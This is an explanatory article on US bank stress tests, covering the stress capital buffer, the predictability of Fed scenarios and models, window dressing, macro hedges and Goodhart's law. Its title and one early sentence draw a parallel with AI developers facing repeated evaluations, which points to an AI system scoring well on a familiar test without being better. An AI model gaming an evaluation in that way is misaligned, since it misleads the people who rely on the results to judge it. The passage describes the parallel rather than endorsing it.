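# Bank Stress Tests That Repeat: Predictability, Gaming and the Disclosure of Models, with the Parallel in AI Evaluation

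## How does a bank stress test work, and what could a bank learn about it in advance?

A bank stress test estimates what a severe recession would do to a bank. A supervisor sets out hypothetical paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. The supervisor or the bank then works out what the bank would lose and earn along those paths, and how much capital it would have left at the lowest point. Authorities in the United States and Europe have run such tests on their largest banks since the financial crisis of 2007–09. The US test is annual, and since 2020 its result has helped determine how much capital each large bank must hold.

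A bank can study a stress test that is repeated, and it may use what it learns to become safer or only to score better. The difference has mattered more since 30 September 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, voted 6–1 to take public comment every year on its scenarios and models (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). AI developers face a similar choice with evaluations they have seen before.

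### Capital and the CET1 ratio

A bank lends mostly money that it has taken as deposits or borrowed. Its capital is what would remain for the shareholders if it repaid all of that money. When borrowers default, the losses reduce capital first, and depositors are at risk only once the capital is gone. Regulators look mainly at common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, which is essentially shareholders' equity.

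Regulators compare a bank's common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) lists the weights as 0% of value for US Treasury securities, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. Suppose a bank has $400 billion of Treasuries, $400 billion of mortgages and $800 billion of corporate loans. Its assets total $1.6 trillion, but its risk-weighted assets are $0 + $200 billion + $800 billion, or $1 trillion. If it has $120 billion of CET1 capital, its CET1 ratio is 12.0%.

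The risk weights depend on an asset's category, so a loan to a financially strong company and a loan to a weak one can have the same weight. The weights also describe the bank as it is today. The stress test adds a forecast and a much finer breakdown of what the bank owns.

### From the scenario to the capital requirement

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) first builds a scenario by choosing a path for unemployment and fitting the other variables to it. *Supervisory Stress Tests* (Hirtle and Lehnert, 2014) counted more than two dozen variables. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks with large trading books also face a global market shock, a set of sudden price moves whose losses all appear in the first quarter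 of the projection.

Banks send the Fed monthly, quarterly and annual reports, many of them loan by loan, with details of the borrower and the collateral. The Fed runs these data and the scenario through its own models, including separate ones for mortgages, credit cards, corporate loans, securities, revenues and expenses. Hirtle and Lehnert explain that the Fed estimates the models on data from the whole industry, so the coefficients describe average behaviour and differences between banks' results come almost entirely from the data each bank reports. A bank that picks its borrowers with unusual care, in ways the reporting forms do not record, therefore gets little credit for it in the test, and a careless bank with similar-looking loans is penalised only slightly.

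The projection covers nine quarters. For each quarter, the models project the bank's revenue, expenses and losses. The net result raises or lowers the bank's capital, which the Fed divides by projected risk-weighted assets to get its capital ratio. The Fed also assumes that banks keep lending through the recession, because a bank that projected its own balance sheet could raise its projected ratio by assuming it would shrink.

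The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) gives model projections for 32 banks of $719 billion in revenue after expenses and $718 billion in loan-loss provisions and other losses over nine quarters. Although the two almost cancel, the banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% before climbing back to 12.7%, because the losses arrive sooner than the income that offsets them. The capital requirement depends on the low point, since later profits can't help a bank that has already failed.

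The Fed turns the low point into a stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, its reform proposal of October 2025, defines the calculation as the fall in the CET1 ratio from its start to its lowest point, plus four quarters of planned common dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. There is a floor of 2.5%:

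Stress capital buffer = the larger of (starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio + planned dividends) and 2.5%.

Suppose that by the worst quarter the invented bank's losses have exceeded its income by $28 billion, while its risk-weighted assets stay at $1 trillion. Its capital falls from $120 billion to $92 billion, and its capital ratio falls by 2.8 percentage points, from 12.0% to 9.2%. It plans to pay $4 billion in dividends, or 0.4% of risk-weighted assets. Adding the dividends to the fall in the ratio gives a buffer of 3.2%, which is above the floor. The table adds two cases in which the same bank does better in the test.

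| Lowest CET1 ratio | Fall from 12.0% | Fall plus dividends | Buffer | Buffer in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 2.8 points | 3.2% | 3.2% | $32 billion |
| 9.7% | 2.3 points | 2.7% | 2.7% | $27 billion |
| 10.2% | 1.8 points | 2.2% | 2.5% (floor) | $25 billion |

The buffer is added to a 4.5% minimum, and the largest banks also face a surcharge, according to Particle News' *Fed sets final bank by bank capital requirements effective Oct 1*. A bank whose ratio falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Leaving the surcharge aside, the invented bank needs a ratio of 7.7%, or $77 billion in capital, to avoid those limits.

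Half a point in the test is therefore worth $5 billion to the bank. It could pay that money out to shareholders, or it could keep the $77 billion and, at the new requirement of 7.2%, carry nearly $70 billion more in risk-weighted assets. A further half point is worth only $2 billion, because the requirement then reaches its floor and better scores don't lower it further.

So the reward for a better score differs a good deal from bank to bank. In the 2026 test PNC's ratio fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%, and with a result like that a bank is at the floor unless its dividends are very large. Goldman Sachs fell from 14.3% to 11.4%, which is over the floor before any dividends, and every tenth of a point would count. (The 2026 results in fact moved nobody's buffer: the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted in February to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027, while it considered public comments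 on the models.)

### From an emergency measure to an annual test

The first US stress test began in February 2009, in the middle of the financial crisis. Supervisors tested the 19 largest US-owned bank holding companies, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters then expected. Hirtle and Lehnert report that ten of the 19 were short of capital, by a total of $185 billion, or $75 billion after counting asset sales and other steps already under way. Supervisors set each bank's target in dollars, so no bank could meet it by cutting back its lending. The Treasury offered capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, and of the ten, only Ally Financial needed it.

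Banks could do very little to prepare, because none had taken such a test before and the balance sheets being examined dated from before the test began.

That changed once the exercise became routine. In 2011 the Fed began an annual review in which it could block a bank's dividends and buybacks, either because the projected capital was too low or because it thought the bank's planning was poor. It soon added tests under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the crisis. In 2020 it introduced the stress capital buffer, and it gave up its power to object on grounds of poor planning. Michael Barr regrets part of that change in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Barr, a Fed governor who helped to design the 2009 test at the Treasury and who opposed the recent reforms, argues that the buffer narrowed the range of facts the Fed could weigh about an individual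 bank. The buffer also tied a large sum of money to one projected number.

The test now covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. The larger ones take it every year and the smaller ones generally every second year, which is why the Federal Reserve (2026) counted 32 participants in 2026 and 22 in 2025.

### Whose models?

The US test is top-down because the Fed's models project the losses. Supervisors call the European tests bottom-up because they start with the banks' own projections. In the rounds of 2009 to 2011, European authorities gave banks a common scenario, the banks calculated their own results, and supervisors reviewed and adjusted them. The European Banking Authority now runs the European Union's test every two years, and the banks still make the first projections.

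In a top-down test, supervisors build independent models, which requires enormous amounts of comparable data and the staff to handle them. In a bottom-up test, they rely on the banks' models and benefit from what each bank knows about its own customers, but Hirtle and Lehnert point to the "obvious incentive" for banks to play down their losses. A bank can change its balance sheet and the data that describe it under either design, but it can change the model only in a bottom-up test. The two designs can overlap. The 2009 US test combined the banks' projections with those of supervisors, and many US banks still run a parallel test of their own on the Fed's scenario.

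### What a bank can know beforehand

In debates over stress tests, "predictable" may refer to the scenario, the models, the measurement date or the result. A bank can know one of these without knowing the others, and each is useful for a different purpose.

The Fed's rules require it to release the final version of the scenario by 15 February, but the 2026 test started from balance sheets at the end of 2025. By the time the final version came out, a bank could no longer rearrange the loans under test. It could have guessed the scenario earlier, however, because the Fed has published its principles for designing scenarios since 2013, and in 2019 it added a formula for house prices relative to income. Barr notes that the framework puts peak unemployment at 10% or more. A bank that can guess the scenario's recession can buy protection that pays out in that recession and in few others.

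A bank that knows the models can tell which assets the test treats harshly and which it treats lightly. Even before the recent reforms, the Federal Reserve described its methods in public every year, though not in full. It also changes its models slowly. In February 2026 it announced that it would mostly reuse the previous year's models, and it listed the exceptions. A bank can work out some of what the Fed doesn't disclose, because each June it sees the losses the Fed projects on loans the bank itself reported, and over several years it accumulates inputs and matching outputs. Outsiders can learn a little from the results too. In 2026, ten of the 32 banks have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%, which looks more like a standard figure than ten separate estimates. Hirtle and Lehnert expected banks to try to reverse-engineer any models that stayed secret. They also worried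 that publication might lead banks to adopt the Fed's models as their own and share the same blind spots, which they call a "model monoculture".

Banks know the measurement date, or jump-off date, in advance. It has been 31 December, although the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed moving it to 30 September. A bank can therefore make its finances look as strong as possible on that day without knowing how the models work.

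A bank may also forecast its likely result quite well from last year's figure and its own calculations, and still not know how to change it. The Federal Reserve sees a benefit here, since a bank that understands how much capital each line of business will require can plan its lending further ahead. But Barr sees a risk that a bank sure of its next result will run down the capital that banks normally hold above their requirement in case the test goes badly. The bank would then have less capital when a real recession arrives, even though nobody had manipulated anything.

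### Gaming, window dressing and Goodhart's law

Stress tests are supposed to change what banks do. If risky lending requires more capital, some banks will do less of it, as intended. A bank games the test when it changes something the test measures in a way that improves its result without a matching fall in its underlying risk. Barr describes gaming in similar terms, as cutting capital requirements "without materially reducing risks", and says some banks did this in the late 2010s with hedges against a deep recession.

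Suppose a bank holds $20 billion of credit card loans. In the 2026 test, the average projected loss rate was 17.1% on cards and 1.5% on ordinary domestic mortgages. If the bank permanently replaces its card loans with mortgages, its projected losses fall by about $3.1 billion, ignoring the card interest it gives up. If the models are roughly right about both kinds of loan, the change actually makes the bank safer, which is the purpose of the test.

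Now suppose the bank stays in the card business but has learned which features of a borrower the card model uses. It swaps its loans for others that look better on those features but default just as often. This is gaming, because it lowers the bank's projected losses without lowering its real ones. The bank could also sell the card loans in the last week of December to a buyer who has agreed to sell them back in January, which leaves it as risky as before for the other 51 weeks. Gaming that relies on a temporary change around the measurement date is called window dressing.

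In practice, gaming is a matter of degree. A trade might cut projected losses by $3 billion and true losses by $1 billion, so that a third of the improvement is real. The definition also doesn't require bad intent. A bank that expands each year wherever the capital charge looks low will drift towards assets whose risk the models understate.

This drift is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The law is often summarized as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Fed estimates its models on past loans, most of which banks made without considering the models, and in those data projected losses and real risk move together. By Goodhart's reasoning, once billions of dollars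 depend on the projection, banks have a reason to seek out assets whose risk the models understate, and the more of these they hold, the less accurately the projection reflects their real risk. The law does not predict how quickly this happens, so a stress test could lose a little of its accuracy over twenty years or a great deal in three.

The June results cannot show why a bank improved either. A bank could report the same improvement after selling its riskiest loans, finding a gap in a model, or temporarily moving its loans elsewhere over the new year. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the test: balance sheets on ordinary days between measurement dates, market prices that reflect the bank's risk, or its losses in a real downturn.

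## How predictable have the results and the scenarios become?

A bank can forecast some parts of the test much better than others. Projected loan losses follow nearly the same pattern every year, and the scenario is almost always a deep recession with falling interest rates. But the fall in a bank's capital ratio can change by a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned in July 2019 that tests that did not evolve could become "a compliance exercise". Tarullo, a former Fed governor, opens *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) with that warning and argues that the tests have become more predictable.

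### Projected losses

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compares each year's published loss projections with the previous year's, by bank and by type of loan, for the 18 banks that the Fed tested in 2012, 2013 and 2014. It uses logarithms of the dollar losses so that the biggest banks don't dominate the result. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.97 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would mean that the two years' figures fell on a straight line.

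Those figures overstate how predictable the test was. JPMorgan Chase has far more loans than State Street and will lose more in any recession, so even two very different tests would give highly correlated dollar losses. The loss rate (losses as a share of the loans) removes the effect of size. When Glasserman and Tangirala pooled the loss rates for all banks and loan types, the correlation was 0.58 for the first pair of years and 0.74 for the second. One outlier lowered both correlations, the Fed's 2013 projection that Goldman Sachs would lose 49.8% of a small book of corporate loans. Without it, they are 0.84 and 0.90.

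The correlation rose for every type of loan, from 0.66 to 0.98 for credit cards and from 0.37 to 0.46 for corporate loans. Glasserman and Tangirala also tried to forecast loss rates from banks' actual loan write-offs and share prices, but these added little to forecasts based on the previous year's stress test.

They offer an innocent explanation themselves. Loan portfolios change slowly. A bank that specialises in credit cards this year will probably do so next year, and card loans lose more than mortgages in most recessions. A test that gave very different loss rates for the same loans every year would be a bad test.

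The slow change in banks' portfolios explains much of the high correlation, but it doesn't easily explain the increase, because portfolios were changing slowly throughout. A more likely reason is that the Fed's models were changing less from year to year, although two pairs of years are too few to establish a trend. Slow portfolio change also doesn't easily explain the correlation in trading losses, since banks turn over their trading positions much faster than their loans. Among the six banks with trading results in all three years, one year's trading losses still accounted for 91% of the variation in the next year's in the first pair of years and 87% in the second. Bank size could also explain some of that, because the losses were measured in dollars.

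For the 22 banks in both the Federal Reserve's 2025 and 2026 results, projected loss rates correlate at 0.99 between the two years, both for loans overall and for credit cards. For corporate loans the correlation is 0.75, or 0.97 without Morgan Stanley, whose projected loss rate jumped from 15.3% to 48.5%. Goldman's rate was a similar outlier in 2013. This pair of years probably overstates the test's predictability, because the Fed reused most of its models in 2026.

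Trading losses, on the other hand, have become hard to predict. For the same six banks that Glasserman and Tangirala studied, the correlation between 2024 and 2025 is slightly negative, at −0.29. Goldman Sachs is the main reason: its projected trading and counterparty losses dropped from $18.0 billion to $0.3 billion. (Its "other losses" rose from $2.6 billion to $7.5 billion, so the combined drop was smaller, from $20.6 billion to $7.8 billion.)

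Loss rates for the whole industry have also been steady. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2020* (2020) lists projected losses on all loans of 6.9% in 2014 and 6.1% in both 2015 and 2016. The rate was 7.1% in 2024, 6.6% in 2025 and 6.9% in 2026. For credit cards, it was 17.6%, 16.9% and 17.1% in those three years. A bank deciding whether to expand its card business could have assumed a stressed loss rate of about 17% and been nearly right each time.

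### One kind of recession

In 2014 the Fed published results for two scenarios, "adverse" and "severely adverse". Each scenario consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have differed in many ways. For each of 30 banks, Glasserman and Tangirala fitted a straight line relating the bank's loss rates in the severely adverse scenario to those in the adverse scenario, across up to seven types of loan. On average the line accounted for 96% of the variation (an R² of 0.96). For most banks the slope was between 1.1 and 1.3.

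As an invented example, suppose a bank loses 4% on mortgages, 6% on corporate loans and 14% on credit cards in the milder scenario. If the harsher scenario raises every loss by 25%, the losses become 5%, 7.5% and 17.5%, and the R² is exactly 1. If the harsher scenario is instead a housing crash, with losses of 9% on mortgages, 7% on corporate loans and 12% on credit cards, the R² drops to about 0.68.

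It doesn't drop further because cards remain the worst loans in both cases. Some of the 0.96 therefore reflects the riskiness of cards, and a high R² alone does not prove that two scenarios are alike. But with an R² of 0.96, the loans that suffer most can't have changed much between the scenarios, which differed mainly in severity. Slowly changing portfolios can't explain this result, because both scenarios applied to the same loans on the same date. Glasserman and Tangirala call the pattern an artifact of the testing process and suggest scenarios that differ in kind.

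Capital requirements now depend on one severely adverse scenario, and its main features recur. The Federal Reserve (2026) sets the last two side by side:

| | 2025 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in real GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Lowest three-month Treasury rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
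| Ten-year Treasury yield after its fall | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The peak unemployment rate is the easiest number to guess, because the Fed's design rules set a minimum of 10%. Unemployment rose by 5.9 points in the 2025 scenario and by 5.5 points in the 2026 one, peaking at 10% in both. The rule makes the hypothetical recession steeper when the real economy is doing well, which is sensible because banks tend to take more risk in good times. It also lets banks predict a 10% peak a year ahead whenever unemployment is low.

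Interest rates usually fall in the Fed's scenarios. The Levy Economics Institute traces this to the Fed's scenario model, which treats inflation as the result of strong demand. When unemployment rises in the model, demand and inflation weaken and the central bank cuts rates. The model leaves out recessions in which rising costs keep inflation and interest rates high. This omission became harder to ignore after the rate increases of 2022 and 2023.

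The Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest US banks, disputes the claim that the scenarios are much the same each time. *Pairing Words with Analysis*, its reply to Tarullo, compares how much nine scenario variables differed from test to test in 2011–2016 and in 2017–2023. On average, the variability was 1.36 times as high in the later period. European GDP and corporate bond yields varied more, while unemployment, share prices and commercial property prices varied less.

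The average summarizes these mixed results poorly. If one variable became twice as variable and another half as variable, the average ratio would be 1.25, which looks like an increase. The Forum also measures how far each variable moves, and a scenario can be deeper one year and shallower the next while remaining the same kind of recession. The evidence shows that a bank cannot just reuse last year's numbers, but it can still expect unemployment to rise and property prices to fall, which is most of what it needs to know to pick assets that do well in the test.

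### What investors learn from the results

If investors could predict the results perfectly, publishing them would not move share prices. Glasserman and Tangirala compared 17 banks' projected loss rates in the Fed's 2014 results with how their share prices moved on the trading day after the release, excluding the movement explained by the general market. The correlation was only 0.12. They then used only the part of each loss rate that the previous year's result had failed to predict, and the correlation was 0.29. It should have been negative, because an unexpectedly large loss should push a share price down.

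Neither figure is statistically significant. But with 17 banks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect on that one day could easily have gone undetected.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2015), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different design. They argued that good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average, so they measured the size of each bank's unusual share-price movement, regardless of direction. They compared movements over three days around each of nine Fed announcements between 2009 and 2015 with those on ordinary days, generally in the 120 trading days before.

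The average unusual movement around the announcements was 2.75%. Movements were larger than normal on all nine dates and significantly larger on seven. Trading volume was also significantly higher on seven dates. The price of insurance against a bank's default reacted significantly only in 2009, during the crisis.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Glasserman and Tangirala tested whether banks with larger projected loan losses lost market value. Flannery and colleagues tested whether investors learned anything from the announcements, which also included projected revenue and, on some dates, the Fed's decisions on banks' dividend plans.

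Investors might have been reacting only to how the Fed would treat a bank, so Flannery and colleagues also examined large banks outside the test. If treatment were all that mattered, the biggest of them should have reacted most, because they were the most likely to face the test later. Size made no significant difference. Banks whose shares normally moved with the tested banks' shares reacted most, which suggests that investors had learned something about the condition of the industry. This is the stronger evidence on whether the results contain news, because it covers nine dates rather than one. It does not show that the loan losses were the news, and it ends five years before the Fed tied the results to capital requirements by formula.

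### Why capital buffers still swing

Banks have long complained that their capital requirements are too volatile, which seems inconsistent with the test being so predictable. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, reports in *US Stress Test Capital Requirements Are Excessively Volatile and Overestimate Losses* that for the eight largest US banks between 2012 and 2021, the projected fall in the CET1 ratio had a standard deviation of 1.06 percentage points, against 0.47 for their actual ratios. The comparison is a little unfair, because banks try to keep their actual ratios steady.

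The buffers themselves provide better evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*, a proposal of April 2025, calculates that between 2020 and 2024 a bank's buffer moved up or down by an average of 0.65 percentage points a year, about a sixth of the average buffer of 3.88%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, 0.65 points is $6.5 billion. The average movement was 0.37 points at the largest banks and 1.02 points in the next tier. The buffer cannot fall below 2.5%, which hides some of the movement in the underlying results.

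The complaint is justified, and the losses are predictable too. A correlation shows whether banks keep their positions relative to one another, so it doesn't change if they all rise or fall by the same amount. That is roughly what happened between 2024 and 2025. Among the 22 banks tested in both years, the projected fall in the CET1 ratio changed by an average of 1.2 percentage points and became smaller at 20 of them, but the falls in the two years still correlate at 0.96.

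Loan losses had little to do with the change at some of the biggest banks. The Federal Reserve's 2024 results and the two later sets give these projections for Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, in billions of dollars except for the last column:

| Bank and test | Loan-loss provisions | Revenue after expenses | Trading and counterparty losses | Fall in CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, 2024 | 62.6 | 32.3 | 12.1 | 2.7 points |
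| Bank of America, 2025 | 61.3 | 49.6 | 7.4 | 1.7 points |
| Bank of America, 2026 | 69.5 | 66.2 | 6.6 | 1.5 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 5.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2025 | 20.3 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2026 | 23.4 | 52.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 points |

Bank of America's provisions barely changed between the 2024 and 2025 tests, but its projected revenue rose by $17.3 billion and its capital ratio fell by one percentage point less. In 2026 its provisions rose by $8.2 billion, but the fall in its capital ratio still got smaller because revenue rose by twice that amount.

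The fall in capital is the difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either can move it a lot. In the 2026 test, 5% more revenue across the 32 banks would have added $36 billion over the nine quarters, or about 0.3% of their risk-weighted assets. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show why the industry-wide fall shrank from 1.8 points in 2025 to 1.6 points in 2026. Higher loan losses deepened it by 0.2 points, while higher net interest income (what banks earn on loans and securities minus what they pay for funds) reduced it by 0.5 points.

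Banks can predict some of these swings because they know their own recent revenue, which the Fed's models carry forward into the hypothetical recession, and they see the final scenario months before the results. Outsiders can predict some of them too. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expected regional banks that had skipped the 2025 test to do better in 2026 than in 2024, and that Citizens and KeyCorp were among those that did.

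Other swings would be hard to foresee. The industry's fall in capital under the test shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025, and the Fed attributed part of the change to "unintended volatility" in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

The Fed plans to steady the buffers by averaging two years' results from 2028, and it accepts that banks may then hold less spare capital, the risk that Barr raised. The year-to-year swings are much less of an obstacle to a bank choosing which loans to make, because for that it needs to know how harshly the test treats one kind of loan compared with another, and those differences have hardly changed.

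## Have banks adjusted their balance sheets to suit the test?

Some banks have. Tarullo thinks the Fed had revealed enough by 2021 for banks to reconstruct much of its model. A few years earlier, some banks had already found protection that worked much better in the test than it would have in a recession, though the evidence for this comes from one Fed governor. Statistical studies cover many more banks, but most of the changes they report either actually reduced risk or can be interpreted in more than one way. The best statistical evidence of gaming concerns a related capital rule, the surcharge on the largest banks.

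### Insurance against the scenario

In his 2025 speech, Barr described "macro hedges" that some banks began using in the late 2010s. Many were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely. At some banks they cut projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and Barr argues that this would have become prohibitively expensive once a real downturn began.

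He doesn't say exactly what the banks bought. A simple example would be put options on a share index, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose the index stands at $100 and a bank buys 150 million three-month puts with a selling price of $70. The puts pay nothing unless the index falls by more than 30%. If traders expect share prices to swing by 35% a year and interest rates are zero, each put is worth about 11 cents under the standard option-pricing formula, so the bank pays about $17 million. If the index fell to $50, each put would pay $20, for a total of $3 billion.

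The test applies the global market shock all at once, so even a put that expires within weeks counts, and the $3 billion gain reduces projected losses by the same amount. The invented bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so its capital ratio falls by 0.3 percentage points less, and its buffer drops from 3.2% to 2.9%.

There was no such buffer in the late 2010s, but banks had a similar incentive to lower their projected losses. Tarullo explains that the Fed would approve a bank's capital plan only if its capital stayed above the minimums after the hypothetical losses and all the dividends and buybacks it planned for the next two years. For a bank at that limit, each dollar less in projected losses allowed it to pay shareholders one dollar more.

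In a real recession, share prices usually fall over many months. Suppose the index drops to $80 in the first three months, so the puts expire worthless. Renewing the protection for the next quarter is now far more expensive, because the index is much closer to the $70 strike price and traders expect bigger swings, say 50% a year. The same puts cost about $3.50 each, or $520 million in total, which is 30 times the original price, and the bank has to find the money just as its borrowers are starting to default. If it doesn't renew, it goes through the rest of the recession unprotected, having already paid out capital because it had the hedge.

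The puts in this example would pay in full if shares halved within a single quarter, so they do protect the bank against a sudden crash. But the bank gets credit for being safer in a long recession.

Barr says only that supervisors eventually dealt with such attempts through the supervisory process. He does not name the banks or say when supervisors responded, so it is unclear how many banks used the hedges or for how long. His speech appears to be the only public account of the hedges, and he described them while arguing against disclosing the Fed's models. But as the Fed's vice chair for supervision from 2022, he was well placed to know what supervisors had found.

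There is some indirect support from the options market. *a cornered market* (2015), a blog post, reproduces a Bloomberg report that S&P 500 puts, which pay out if the index falls, often cost twice as much as the matching calls, which pay out if it rises. Rocky Fishman, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, thought the most likely reason was demand from banks facing the stress test, because the severely adverse scenario included a very large fall in share prices. But he was inferring that demand from prices, which might instead have reflected investors' nervousness after six years of rising shares, and this was a few years before the period Barr described. Fishman's account is compatible with Barr's claim that the hedges were cheap, since a put that costs twice as much as a call can still be cheap relative to what it would pay in the test.

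Not all Fed officials expected this behaviour. Money and Banking's *Ensuring Stress Tests Remain Effective* reports that Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, said in December 2017 that banks that were told the rules would "comply with the rules" and that he wasn't worried about gaming. But a bank can game the test while complying with the rules. Nothing in Barr's account suggests that the banks with macro hedges broke any rule.

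### More capital, but thinner margins at some banks

The biggest change in banks' balance sheets since 2009 is a real increase in equity. By the Fed's estimate, the common equity ratio of the tested banks rose from 4.9% in early 2009 to 12.3% at the end of 2018, and Tarullo partly credits the tests. Extra equity absorbs losses in any recession, whether or not it resembles the Fed's scenario. A bank can also raise its ratio by shrinking, but Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks' Behavior*, found that banks met higher capital ratios by issuing equity. The study used the Fed's rule for selecting banks to separate the effect of the tests from banks' own choices.

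The tests also led to better record-keeping. In 2009, supervisors were startled to find that many of the largest banks needed days to add up what a single trading partner owed them across the whole company. Tarullo says the tests' data requirements forced banks with poor systems to fix them.

A bank can raise more capital and still hold as little as possible above what the test requires. *Stress testing convergence* (Gutierrez Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane, 2016) followed 18 banks through the tests of 2012 to 2015 and measured how far each capital ratio stood above its minimum at the projected low point. The smallest margin at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley averaged 0.4 percentage points in 2014 and 0.2 points in 2015. At State Street and BNY Mellon, which mainly hold securities for investors, the margin on the leverage ratio (capital divided by assets without risk weights) shrank from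 1.8 to 0.6 points in a year. Regional banks kept margins of more than two points.

The average margin on common equity across all 18 banks rose from 1.7 points in 2012 to 2.5 points in 2014 and 2015, so the decline was not general. Some margins also shrank because regulators were raising the minimums. Still, Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues think that steadier results let some banks estimate the Fed's projections and plan their payouts to fit.

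Investors may have encouraged banks to ask for large payouts. A bank that asked to pay out too much could submit a smaller request, which the industry called taking a "Mulligan", after the golfer's second try. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did so in 2015. Over the tests of 2013 to 2015, shares in banks that took a Mulligan did about half a percentage point better in the three days after the results than shares in banks that passed straight away. The cases were few, and Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues warn that the differences in their study may not be statistically significant.

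Running a thin margin is an early sign of the thinner cushions that Barr expects from a more predictable test. It isn't gaming, because it leaves the projected losses unchanged, and it doesn't reduce risk either.

### Lending to safer borrowers

According to Gandhi and Purnanandam's *United They Fall* (2021), Acharya, Berger and Roman (2018) found that tested banks reduced lending to relatively risky borrowers. Cortés and colleagues (2020) also found that the tests changed how banks lend.

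A study by Suzanne Steele and co-authors reaches a similar conclusion. It compares banks just above and just below the size thresholds for the test, since these banks should otherwise be similar. Brattle's *Suzanne Steele Authors Article on Stress Testing and Bank Business Patterns*, a notice from Steele's consulting firm, reports that the test led banks to move out of higher-risk assets and that their lending became more concentrated as a result. The comparison isolates the effect of the test well, as long as banks don't manage their size to stay below the thresholds. But it is most informative about banks near the thresholds, which are far smaller than JPMorgan Chase.

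The Fed wanted banks to lend less to risky borrowers. To show that banks were gaming the test instead, a researcher would have to find that the borrowers they dropped were no more likely to default than the ones they kept, which the reported findings don't show.

They don't show that the whole financial system became safer, either. A risky company that loses its loan from a large bank may borrow from a small bank or an investment fund, in which case the risk has only moved. The concentration that Steele and co-authors found is a separate concern, because similar loans tend to go bad together.

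### Have the tested banks become more alike?

Gandhi and Purnanandam start from a simple model of a bank that can hold two assets. Each asset carries some recession risk, which is in the regulator's model, and some other risk that only the bank knows about. Without the test, the bank weighs both risks. With the test, only the recession risk affects its capital requirement, so the bank may choose an asset that does well in the test over one that it is better at managing. If the test matters enough to them, banks with different skills end up with similar portfolios.

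To see whether this happened, Gandhi and Purnanandam measured how closely bank shares moved together after removing the effect of the general market. The average correlation between pairs of banks was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. After 2013, the year of the first test under the Dodd-Frank Act, it climbed to about 0.40 by the end of 2019. The correlation among shares in insurers and other financial companies did not follow the same pattern.

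They then compared banks above and below $10 billion in assets, then the threshold for a test under the act. After allowing for size and debt, the correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. Tested banks' shares also reacted more similarly than before to five of six market and economic variables related to the Fed's scenarios, including house prices and expected share-price swings. The tested banks' assets and sources of income became more alike too.

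Tested banks might have grown alike because they follow the same rules, rather than because they were trying to suit the test. Tarullo notes that the section of the Dodd-Frank Act that introduced stress tests also brought stricter rules on capital, liquidity and concentration for larger banks. Gandhi and Purnanandam partly answer this objection by finding that the correlation also rose among the smaller tested banks, which ran their own tests and which the Fed did not consider systemically important.

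They also looked at banks that failed a test, which had the strongest reason to change. Afterwards, these banks' shares did move more like those of other tested banks. But Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues report that most failures up to 2015 were over the quality of a bank's planning and risk management. A bank that fixes its planning may come to look like its competitors without rearranging its loans to suit the test's model, so the share movements are less persuasive evidence than they would be if the banks had failed because of their projected losses.

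The result that comes closest to showing gaming involves risks outside the test. Gandhi and Purnanandam built a portfolio whose returns were unrelated to the variables in the stress scenarios. After 2013, the sensitivity of banks' shares to that portfolio rose more at tested banks than at untested ones, as the model predicts for banks that swap tested risks for untested ones. This does not establish that the tested banks' total risk stayed the same, because a bank that gives up a large tested risk and takes on a small untested one becomes safer.

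### The year-end surcharge

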